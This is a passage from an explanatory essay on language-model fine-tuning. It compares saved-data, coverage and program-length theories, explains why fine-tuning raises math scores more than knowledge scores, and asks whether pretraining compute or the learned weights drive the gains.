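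The result supports the idea that larger models already have more of the ability, but the number 29 may not be reliable. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model, and its AIME score fell after 100 traces, then rose after 200. Differences in the traces, tests or training settings could explain the conflict.

### Where the theories disagree

The saved-data theory treats loss as a measure of how much a model has learned, while the coverage theory predicts that lower loss will sometimes accompany worse performance. The experiment with 29 traces supports the coverage theory on this point. The small models' loss on unseen traces improved, but their reasoning scores hardly rose or even fell, possibly because the models had learned mainly the wording of the traces.

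The theories also imply different limits on fine-tuning. Under the saved-data formula, more fine-tuning data can always replace pretraining at a fixed model size, although the amount needed may be impractical. Coverage implies a practical limit for methods that rely on the model's own attempts, because the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but training on solutions from outside the model can overcome this limit. The program-length theory matches each score with the length of the shortest program that reaches it, but doesn't determine how long that program can get.

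Raghavendra and colleagues' steady accuracy gains would help compare the two bit-based measures. For Vergara-Browne and colleagues, such gains only show that higher scores require longer programs. Donoway and colleagues would also check whether the information absorbed per example rises or falls as the dataset grows. A rise would suggest the extra data teaches the model something new, while a steady fall would suggest it makes an existing ability more reliable. An accuracy curve alone can't distinguish these cases.

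### Why mathematics gains more than knowledge

Donoway and colleagues offer a simple model that helps explain why fine-tuning usually adds little to scores on knowledge tests but much more to scores in mathematics. If a lesson reduces the loss by Δ bits on the share π of questions to which it applies, the average improvement is πΔ. For a general habit such as checking calculations, π is close to 1 in mathematics, while for a single fact it is tiny.

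Coverage is a second reason. Small improvements in each step add up over a ten-step solution, but many knowledge questions depend mainly on recalling one fact.

Program length can be used to roughly compare how much information it takes to raise scores on math and on factual recall. On GSM8K, 4,358 bits raised the Olmo 3 model's score by at least 43 points, or about 100 bits per point. In the earlier example of a test drawn from 10 million facts, learning a million missing facts raised the score by 10 points. At 8 bits per fact, that is 800,000 bits per point. The gap is so large because the program has to contain the missing facts, while the math program mostly brings out skills already in the weights.

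To explain the contrast, the saved-data theory would need separate values of k and α for mathematics and for factual questions, but Hernandez and colleagues measured them only for Python.

Test format also contributes, because the leaderboard let models write out solutions on MATH but not on MMLU-Pro. If reasoning habits also help with many knowledge questions, training on reasoning traces should help more when models can write before they answer. Boizard and colleagues' multiple-choice results fit this prediction, except those for the smallest student models.

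### Whether compute is the cause

Pretraining compute does not appear directly in any of the four theories. The saved-data formula contains model size, and the coverage theorem contains the number of training examples and the complexity of the possible models. Both measures based on bits start from the finished weights. Compute can therefore affect fine-tuning only through its effect on the weights. If two developers reached identical weights, the same fine-tuning would produce the same results, even if one had used ten times more compute.

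More compute usually improves the weights because it allows for more parameters and more text, both of which lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text fell along with loss on the training text, with a nearly constant gap between them. Compute is therefore a good proxy for what a model has learned when developers use similar data and divide the compute sensibly between parameters and tokens, as in the chess experiments.

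Model size may also have a separate effect. The model-size exponent β was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining data, so Hernandez and colleagues suggest that β depends on the architecture and the target task. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best score. But a larger model takes more compute to train on the same text, so these results can't fully separate the effect of size from that of compute.

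The experiment that taught a related skill first gives more direct evidence about the cause, because it changed what the model had learned without making the model larger. The information needed for the next task fell by a factor of 10 to 100, so relevant earlier training can matter much more than its share of total compute suggests. The coverage theory also implies that the content of the pretraining data matters, because it assumes the data contains good responses for the task. If it lacks them, more compute on the same data may not help, which fits the finding that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed weak on the missing subject.
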